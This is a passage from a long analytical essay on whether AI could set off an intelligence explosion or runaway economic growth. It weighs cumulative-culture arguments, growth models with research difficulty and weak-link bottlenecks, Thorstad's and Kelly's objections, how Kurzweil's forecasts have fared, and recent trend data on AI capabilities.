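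Henrich and colleagues including Kline and Boyd replied that the right measure is how many people are in contact, rather than the size of one group, because ideas also arrive from neighbours. This correction is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since nobody has good records of who learned from whom thousands of years ago.

One way around the problem is to use genes as a record of past contact. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) did this for chimpanzees in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, and found that groups whose ancestors had exchanged migrants were more likely to share the most complex tool use. Contact therefore seems to matter even in a species with very little cumulative culture. The evidence that group size alone matters is weaker, and it gives little support to forecasts that progress will rise in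 strict proportion to the number of minds.

### A machine that has read the library

Developers train language models on much of what people have written, so the models start with a large stock of shared knowledge, which chimpanzees never had. Hanson and Yudkowsky both recognized in 2011 that acquiring human knowledge would be an important step for AI. Hanson thought machines were far behind people and would somehow have to acquire what was in people's heads. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood enough to absorb the internet very quickly.

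Later developments partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky was right that accumulating sentences this way would not produce intelligence, and a general learning method did much better. But that method was a neural network, which Yudkowsky had said he was "emphatically not" using, and it needed an enormous amount of human content to work well.

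Early humans had a growing culture and other apes had almost none, which may be why the gap between them became so wide. AI systems will inherit human knowledge, but that gives them no advantage over people, who have access to it too. It also doesn't obviously put one AI project ahead of the others, because rival developers can train on much the same text. For an AI system to pull ahead as humans did, it would have to use this knowledge much better than people can, or add to it much faster.

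A machine might well use accumulated culture better than people do. No person can read more than a tiny part of what has been written, so useful connections between distant fields may have gone unnoticed because no reader knew both. But much of culture was never written down. Burke and Wills could have lived on nardoo if someone had shown them how to prepare it, and laboratories and workshops still depend on skills that people learn by watching. A machine trained on text may lack these skills until it gains them through robots or from patient colleagues.

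The step from no culture to all of human culture can also happen only once. It helps explain why language models became capable so quickly, but it is no reason to expect another leap of the same kind, because further knowledge has to come from a new source.

### A million copies

Developers can run many copies of one model and pass on what each learns. In Henrich's equation, α measures how much skill people lose when they copy each other imperfectly. Software copies perfectly, so α would fall to zero, and even a few copies might never lose a skill the way Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools.

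But if the copies all did exactly the same thing, β would be zero too and nothing would improve, because a million machines making the same attempt would learn no more than one. To make progress they need to try different things, by chance, through different instructions or by working on different problems. In the model, with perfect copying, raising the number of varied learners from a thousand to a million slightly less than doubles the improvement in each generation. They could achieve far more by specializing, as humans do, with each making progress on a different skill.

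Whether copies of an AI model form a culture or a single mind depends on how they share what they learn. If they exchange reports that the others must read, check and sometimes reject, they work much like a scientific community. But the copies have the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent people. If developers instead train a new model on everything the copies did and replace them all with it, each copy's experience becomes part of every successor. No human culture passes on experience this way, and the process is closer to a single mind learning from many bodies at once.

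This difference matters for Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement. In a comment on the 2008 dialogue, Hanson explained that early humans displaced other species because useful genes can't cross between species. Inventions spread among humans by imitation, which limited how far the first inventor could get ahead. Yudkowsky replied that people could not simply install an AI's improved way of thinking in their own heads.

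Both points can hold for the same machine. If an AI discovers a drug or proves a theorem, it can write the result down for anyone to use, as with earlier inventions. An improvement inside the model spreads only to its copies and to developers who can obtain or reproduce it. No human can adopt it directly, so in that respect it is more like a better gene than a better tool. The rise of humans is therefore a good precedent for Hanson as long as AI's gains are mostly results that others can use, but the more they are improvements to the model itself, the more our position would resemble that of the other apes.

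## Whether more intelligence alone could speed up everything else

Intelligence is only one of the inputs to progress. A drug company also needs laboratories, patients and years of trials, and a chip maker needs factories and electricity. If progress needs all of these together, a surge in intelligence might barely change the long-run trend. The effect depends on how quickly research gets harder and how far a slow input can hold back the rest.

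### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For most fields, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If research productivity stayed constant, a team of fixed size could keep a technology improving exponentially forever. Research productivity fell in nearly every case the paper examined.

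| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

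Some of these figures depend on what counts as research. The crop figures cover only research on seeds. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn and rose for cotton. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s, but the years of life saved per published trial then fell from more than 8 per 100,000 people to just over 1 by 2006.

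Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling added far more transistors than the first. Needing more researchers for that is surprising only if one assumes that exponential growth is the natural state of things. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect the forecast for AI, which depends on whether better machines supply extra research fast enough to offset the extra difficulty.

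To measure the difficulty, Bloom and colleagues use the equation

growth rate of *A* = α*A*^(−β) × *S*

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The higher β is, the faster research gets harder as technology improves. For chips, *A* grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.4, and for corn 7.2.

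If machines do the research, and the amount they do rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1 − β), which rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. β is well below 1 for chips, the field where research gets harder most slowly for a given improvement. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that sceptics often cite comes from this field, and it was that large because chips improved so much. For AI software, the central estimate that Davidson and colleagues use corresponds to a β of about 0.83, much closer to 1.

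The figure for the whole economy looks much worse, but a richer economy can also build more machine researchers. In the machine version of Kremer's model, where machines can do all the work, the earlier example allows acceleration for any β below 3. The limit rises to 10 if returns to extra workers diminish more slowly (an exponent of 0.9 on the number of workers instead of two-thirds). So a β of 3.4 could either stop or allow acceleration, depending on how quickly those returns diminish.

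### How one slow input limits the whole

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Machines made food and manufactured goods cheap, and people then spent more of their income on services that had hardly become more efficient. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson finding that uneven innovation across industries has slowed overall US productivity growth.

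Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built Baumol's observation into a model of automation. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. How much a slow task matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, every input is essential, and the economists call the scarce ones weak links.

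The simplest case has two equally important inputs, *A* and *B*, and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

*Y* = 1/(0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Suppose *A* is thinking, which machines supply in growing amounts, and *B* is laboratory work, which stays at 1. As *A* grows, the term 0.5/*A* shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so even an unlimited supply of thinking would only double output. If *A* has 90 per cent of the weight, the limit is 1/0.1, or ten times the starting level.

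| Level of *A* | *A* has 50% of the weight | *A* has 90% | *A* has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Baumol's effect appears in the same example. With equal weights, *A* accounts for half of all spending at first, but only 9 per cent once it has grown tenfold, because it has become so cheap.

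The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited *A* multiplies output by 1.6 if the elasticity is 0.4, by 2 if it is 0.5 and by 16 if it is 0.8. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Aghion and his co-authors show that at exactly 1, growth can become infinite in finite time even if machines do only some of the tasks, provided their share is large enough. Anyone who uses weak links to argue against a singularity therefore needs good evidence that the elasticity is well below 1 and will stay there when machines can do things no earlier machine could.

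An enormous gain in one narrow input can do little for the economy as a whole. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest computers of 2016 performed about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second as those of the Second World War, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same period. Arithmetic was never most of what the economy needed, so this history is weaker evidence about a system that could do most kinds of mental work.

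### When the automated share keeps rising

The tenfold ceiling also assumes that *B* stays fixed. If *B* is human work, people can move from automated tasks to those that remain. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the last tenth would have ten times as many workers, and the ceiling would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. This helps with nursing or teaching, where more people can do more work, but not where the slow input is the time a tumour takes to respond to a drug.

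In reality the automated share rises over time, and the ceiling rises with it. Aghion and colleagues found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year leads to steady exponential growth, so an economy could stay on its old growth path while machines took over nearly all of its tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year eventually gives annual growth of about 2 per cent. The automated share approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, and in their simulation workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

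If machines take over the last tasks too, so that they produce all goods, and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, although output stays finite at any given time. If they also produce all new ideas, output can become infinite in finite time, as long as existing knowledge helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to put dates on this process in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft that first estimates how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year. They calculate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950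 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They asked an AI research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in about 2060, when the last weak links disappear. On this account, AI would continue the long-running replacement of people by improving machines, which could eventually break the trend.

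Critics think even Jones's fastest scenario, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040, is too slow. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, forecasts at least 30 per cent, with automation coming much earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, since that would earn them the most money. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI, so it can't represent AI improving itself, and no digital workers whose number could grow with investment.

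These omissions are serious, and they all make progress in the model slower. But aiming research at a bottleneck doesn't guarantee a solution. Hospitals and schools have had strong reasons to cut costs for decades, and their relative prices rose anyway.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider debate over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Their main argument in favour was that investment can increase the number of AI workers, which restores the feedback between output and the workforce. They also argued that this workforce could expand rapidly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself bring a large gain. They considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, though regulation and physical bottlenecks remained open questions. They concluded that explosive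 growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

Weak links may slow AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if production depends on every link, breaking one of them can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might add little to output and still help an attacker bring down the financial system. AI could therefore badly disrupt human affairs well before growth took off.

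### Thorstad's five arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these points against the more specific claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied, but he doesn't argue that such rapid growth is impossible.

He first argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so it should start with a low probability. Whether the claim is extraordinary depends on what we compare it with, since recent steady growth is the exception on Roodman's curve. But that curve measures economic output, and there is no long record of measurements for intelligence itself.

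Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that AI could cope better than people with the quantity of existing knowledge, but argues that the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find. He also argues that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the gains compound as well. The value of β for chips already includes decades of growing difficulty, and it is still low enough for acceleration if machines did the research.

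Thorstad illustrates his argument from bottlenecks with a computer program. If nine-tenths of the work in a program can become faster and the rest can't, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. This is the 90 per cent case in the table. Programmers can also look for a different method that avoids the slow step, and an AI researcher might be good at this. Factories and mines are harder to redesign, and he thinks it implausible that every process behind AI hardware could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This leaves open the possibility of the same change over several decades.

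Fourth, there are physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that self-improving AI will meet similar obstacles. It surely will at some point, but a limit would prevent a break only if it were close. Davidson and colleagues accept that limits exist but estimate that software alone could improve enormously before reaching them. Their estimate is rough, but it could hold even if transistors stop shrinking, because better training methods can run on the same chips.

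The last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

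Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept this. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years each jump in ability like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, has taken about a thousand times more effective compute. At that rate, the whole gain they expect from software would amount to roughly four such jumps. They agree with Thorstad that speeding up beyond the present pace would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially, but disagree with him about whether machines could supply those inputs.

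Thorstad argues most effectively against particular defences of the intelligence explosion. He says Chalmers's example of Turing shows at most that a small advantage in design ability mattered at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. It can't show that the same advantage would keep mattering through many generations of machines.

He finds a worse problem in Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that improvement becomes easier as machines become more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that computers doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the effort behind chips rose eighteen-fold, which suggests that improvement became harder. Removing this support leaves an intelligence explosion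 unproven but doesn't make it unlikely, since self-improvement can accelerate even while further improvement gets harder.

### Experiments that take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a related objection in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", his word for the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the human body ages just by reading what scientists have already written, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells and patients change.

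One answer is to simulate the experiment. This works well where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power, as when engineers test an aircraft wing on a computer. Kelly replied that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out. Researchers have to compare it with the real thing to learn whether it left out something important. A simulation can still save most of the waiting if it rules out bad ideas and researchers test only the best ones in the laboratory.

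Researchers can also run experiments side by side. If each treatment takes two years to test, testing a hundred at once would take two years instead of two centuries. But if each trial has to build on the results of the last, ten rounds take twenty years however many laboratories there are. A more intelligent scientist could choose better experiments and perhaps need only three rounds, which would take six years. That would be a large acceleration in medicine, but far smaller than the million-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky imagined for thought.

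Robots could run laboratories for all 168 hours of the week and do about four times as much routine work as a laboratory open for forty. They could also build more laboratories, which would remove a shortage of equipment or trained staff, but they couldn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for a mouse to age.

Kelly's objection is weakest for AI software, where experiments are computations. Developers still have to wait for training runs, although Davidson and colleagues note that improving an existing model takes much less time than training a new one. Chip designers have to wait for physical tests. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates, producing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. AI might well shorten these delays, but progress would probably be uneven, with software far ahead of hardware and hardware ahead of medicine.

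### Which bottlenecks delay a break and which prevent it

A fixed waiting time usually only delays a break. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months and is twice as capable as the last. Capability then grows 16-fold in a year and about a thousandfold in two and a half years. The waiting time rules out infinite growth at a finite date, but people living through this growth would hardly notice the difference.

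Tasks that machines can't yet do also cause delay, by an amount that depends on their weight in production. If half of production stayed out of reach permanently, and the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of machine intelligence could do much more than double output unless people could expand the remaining work. If only 1 per cent stayed out of reach, output could rise a hundredfold, which would be a break by any ordinary standard. The same model gives modest growth for decades and then an explosion once machines can do the last of these tasks, so it is risky to infer from today's weak links that growth will always be slow.

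Even if no input is missing, research can get hard enough to prevent runaway growth. This can happen if β is above 1 in AI research and nothing else adds to the research effort. Extra chips, robots and factories could restore the acceleration, but only as fast as people or machines could build them.

An input can prevent a break altogether only if it is essential and impossible to improve, multiply or replace. Few inputs meet all of these conditions. Carnot's theorem, for example, limits how much work a power plant can get from its heat, but not how many plants robots can build. The energy available on Earth is limited, though the limit may be far above present use. The time that biological processes take is closer to a true bottleneck, but it would slow medicine much more than computing.

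Human judgement differs from other bottlenecks because people could choose to keep it. Jones remarks that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Machines may learn to make that decision too, and competition would then push firms to let them. A society that insisted on human approval for important choices would give up some growth, but people would still direct the change.

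## Whether biotechnology and nanotechnology have advanced with computing

If many technologies drive the acceleration together, biotechnology and nanotechnology should have sped up alongside computing, but if machine intelligence is the main driver, they should lag until AI does much of their research. Kurzweil's forecasts help compare these views because they cover particular technologies and usually include dates.

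### How volunteers graded the forecasts

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers on a website called Youtopia graded them separately. Another 34 volunteers later graded 105 statements about 2019, with results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

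| Forecast year | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded himself far more generously. Of the 147 forecasts he counted for 2009, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories together give the 86 per cent success rate that he and his supporters cite.

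Some of the difference comes from how he treats timing. He counts a forecast as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, because the book described decades rather than exact years. He also reads his own wording loosely. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he accepts phones in shirt pockets and iPods worn as pins as examples.

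A percentage of this kind also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed forecast earned half marks. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance for forecasts this specific, but nobody had graded another forecaster's work the same way for comparison.

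The five forecasts that the 2019 graders unanimously judged false all concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. By 2019, speech recognition and machine translation worked well and neural networks were in wide use, as he had predicted, but there was no sign of the carbon nanotube computer chips he had also predicted. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that the technologies did not advance together.

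### Computing power for a thousand dollars

Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that by around 2020, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2001 essay had forecast a slightly higher figure for 2023. Neither forecast came true, according to his later figures. Kurzweil says in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, that a dollar buys half a trillion calculations per second, so $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴, a twentieth of what the 2005 book forecast.

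He told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured something similar for the AI chips that companies bought. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes doubling every year. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then rose very fast as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

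Growth had been even slower in the previous decade. AI Impacts found in 2017 that the price of the cheapest computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that such short-run figures are a poor guide, because Kurzweil's curve has continued almost unbroken from 1900 to 2023. But a slow decade can be hard to see on a chart that covers a century and many powers of ten, and it is enough to throw off a forecast for a particular year.

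Kurzweil's law includes a feedback between success and spending, which appears in Epoch AI's data. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, roughly sixteen-fold, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Most of the growth in computing power therefore came from buying more chips rather than from getting more per dollar.

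### The cost of reading a genome

DNA sequencing is Kurzweil's best example outside computing. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funds. The table combines estimates from NHGRI and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes NHGRI's data.

| Period | Cost of sequencing a human genome | Time for the cost to halve |
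|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to about $3 million | 15 months |
| January 2008 to late 2015 | about $3 million to under $1,500 | under 9 months |
| Late 2015 to May 2022 | under $1,500 to about $500 | about 4 years |

Since 2001 the cost of sequencing DNA has fallen about 190,000-fold, halving every 14 months on average. A technology that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 1,300-fold over the same period. In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that the cost per unit of DNA had halved every year since 1990 and called the progress "perfectly exponential". The average since 2001 is close to his rate, but the decline was uneven. The cost fell by three-quarters between January and October 2008, the year the laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

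This fits Kurzweil's account of one method replacing another, except that the new method also levelled off and nothing comparable replaced it on schedule. Illumina (2025), the leading maker of sequencing machines, puts the price of a genome at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in 2025, again a halving roughly every four years. SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* reports that rival makers offer or promise genomes for $80 to $100. These advertised prices aren't directly comparable with the institute's figures, which include labour and equipment.

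Sequencing costs fell fastest before modern AI had much effect on biology. Sequencing needed ordinary computers to piece the fragments together, but the breakthrough came from chemistry and instruments. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that several technologies can accelerate without machine intelligence leading them. But the institute's figures leave out most of the work of interpreting a genome, and the cost of finding out what a gene does has not fallen by a factor of 190,000.

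### Life expectancy

In the same 2010 essay, Kurzweil accepted that medicine had advanced only linearly because it had depended on accidental discoveries. He argued that it had now become an information technology and would therefore progress exponentially. He had already limited his law to such technologies, saying that it did not apply to the number of blades on a razor.

Life expectancy has shown no such change so far. In the United States, official figures show that it rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79.0 in 2024, or roughly one month per calendar year. Drug overdoses and the Covid-19 pandemic slowed the American gain, but Japanese women, who live longer than almost anyone, also gained only about a month a year over the same period. By Kurzweil's own figures, life expectancy rose from 37 to nearly 80 over the past two centuries, or about two and a half months a year.

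Kurzweil nevertheless expects that people will soon reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He claimed in 2024 that people who look after their health already get back up to four months a year. His claim concerns a careful minority, so national averages can't refute it, but a medical advance on that scale should have some visible effect on those averages.

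In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from his book, Kurzweil (2024) expected the most diligent people to reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. In 2026 he gave the date as 2032. According to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he expects that by 2030 computers will generate millions of possible treatments and test them on simulated humans.

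Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports the sceptics' main objection, that most of the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths through vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation. Saving an infant can add seventy or eighty years to a life, while curing one disease in an eighty-year-old adds far less because other diseases usually soon follow. Even steady medical progress could therefore bring shrinking gains, unless treatments slowed ageing itself. Researchers are testing such treatments, but most are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human studies.

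### Nanobots and brain implants

Nanotechnology has fallen furthest behind Kurzweil's forecasts. Engineers now make chips with features a few nanometres across, and the Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer carry messenger RNA in tiny particles of fat. But nobody has built the nanobots that Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, expected to scan the brain from inside in the 2020s. As evidence of exponential growth, he used counts of nanotechnology citations and patents. These counts measure how much research people do, and they can grow for decades without anyone building a working nanobot.

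Kurzweil now expects nanobots to connect brains to the cloud in the late 2030s. His forecast that people will merge with machines depends on this connection, which present implants are far from achieving. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had implanted its device in only about twenty people by early 2026. Several dozen more people had received other experimental implants. All of these devices use electrodes, and most require surgery on the skull.

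Connections between brains and computers have become faster. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, with about a quarter of the words wrong. If each word carries roughly ten bits of information, her implant transmitted about ten bits a second. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person can already send information to a computer faster by talking to it. Kurzweil's merger would require the brain and the cloud to share thoughts as they form, whereas the Stanford implant picked up the signals for attempted speech and a neural network turned them into words.

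The order of Kurzweil's forecasts has changed too. He had based his forecast of human-level AI on brain scans, but language models reached their present abilities without them. In his 2024 book, he writes that people will build brain–computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". He once expected nanotechnology to help produce AI and now expects the reverse, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's order of events.

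### What AlphaFold sped up

Protein research is the clearest case so far of AI speeding up another science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from the company DeepMind, predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often almost as accurately as an experiment.

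Kurzweil notes that scientists had determined about 170,000 protein shapes by 2022, and that AlphaFold then added more than 200 million. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins whose sequences biologists already knew, though Kurzweil says it "discovered" the proteins. Its predictions are less reliable for proteins that change shape or have no fixed one. Still, researchers can now often find a good prediction in seconds, when they once had to spend years on a structure.

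He also claims that this information will let researchers determine a thousand times faster which medicines work. That doesn't follow, because a protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that attaches to it but doesn't show whether the molecule will help a patient or damage the liver. Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and prepare and eight to test in people. If AI made the first stage a thousand times faster, the drug would still take about eight years.

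Kurzweil's example of fast medicine is Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which he says the company designed in two days with some help from AI. But American regulators authorised it eleven months later, even though governments had removed almost every avoidable delay. The quick design also relied on years of laboratory work on related viruses, which had shown how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape.

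AI could still improve medicine a great deal without shortening trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions cut this to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulations will provide some key safety and effectiveness data in hours instead of years, though he acknowledges that a simulation might miss a danger. Regulators would first have to check simulations against real trials, so the first drugs tested this way would probably not reach patients much sooner.

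### Which field is leading

Computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology have advanced at different rates. Computing and DNA sequencing improved enormously, sequencing in one burst, while nanobots have not arrived and life expectancy has risen slowly. Much of the recent acceleration in other sciences, such as in protein structure and the decoding of brain signals, came from AI. Kurzweil now writes that applying AI to medicine, energy and manufacturing will "accelerate everything".

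This pattern partly supports the view that machine intelligence is the main driver. AI advanced first and has begun to affect a few other areas of research, but its effects have yet to show up in how long people live or in what nanotechnology can build. A long delay before they do would be equally consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions and trials to determine the pace however good AI becomes.

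AI's lead can also be read as a product of earlier developments, including some in biology. AI grew out of cheap chips, many of them first designed for video games, and networks that put a vast amount of human writing in one place. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century and shared freely. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones in other species, using databases filled by cheap sequencing. In this case, advances in biology sped up AI before benefiting from it. Kurzweil similarly writes that AI in general is "evolving from within us" and is not an alien invasion.

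Both readings can be right, because AI may be the product of many older technologies and still become the main cause of what follows. They differ over whether AI will keep depending on those technologies. If predicting how a drug acts in the body takes another half-century of shared experiments, medicine will advance only as fast as laboratories can do them, and AI will be one contributor among several. But if AI systems can choose and run most of those experiments through robots, progress will build on the older fields without depending any longer on the people who work in them.

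## What AI progress and economic statistics have shown so far

AI progress could have sped up without AI being the cause, and AI could be speeding up AI research without yet affecting the economy. Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether AI progress has departed from its earlier trend, whether AI caused the change, and whether economic growth has also departed from its trend.

### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

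Grace (2020) reported on AI Impacts' search for sudden leaps in 37 technological trends, such as the longest bridge span and the power of explosives. The team measured each leap by how many years the old trend would have taken to make the same gain. If a record had been rising by two metres a year and one new structure raised it by sixty metres, the leap counted as thirty years of progress.

AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. The full tally, which includes less certain cases, has 68 jumps of more than ten years. The team looked mainly where people already suspected a jump, so the tally doesn't show how likely one is for a typical technology.

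Jumps of this size are harder in a field that already moves fast. If chips double in density every two years, a ten-year jump requires a sudden 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump requires an improvement of about a million billion times. The method also doesn't count changes of pace. A technology that starts to improve twice as fast shows no jump, even though after ten years it is ten years ahead of its old trend. Most of the recent evidence about AI concerns this kind of acceleration.

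### Whether AI has left its own trend

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less certain than the later one. The index also has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points need not mean gaining twice as much useful ability.

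Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, so progress seems to have moved to a faster rate and stayed there. That looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than Roodman's ever-steepening curve.

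One of the three measures came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a 2026 revision, explains that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR had noticed that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported that estimate. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR found that horizons had been doubling much faster than every seven months since 2024.

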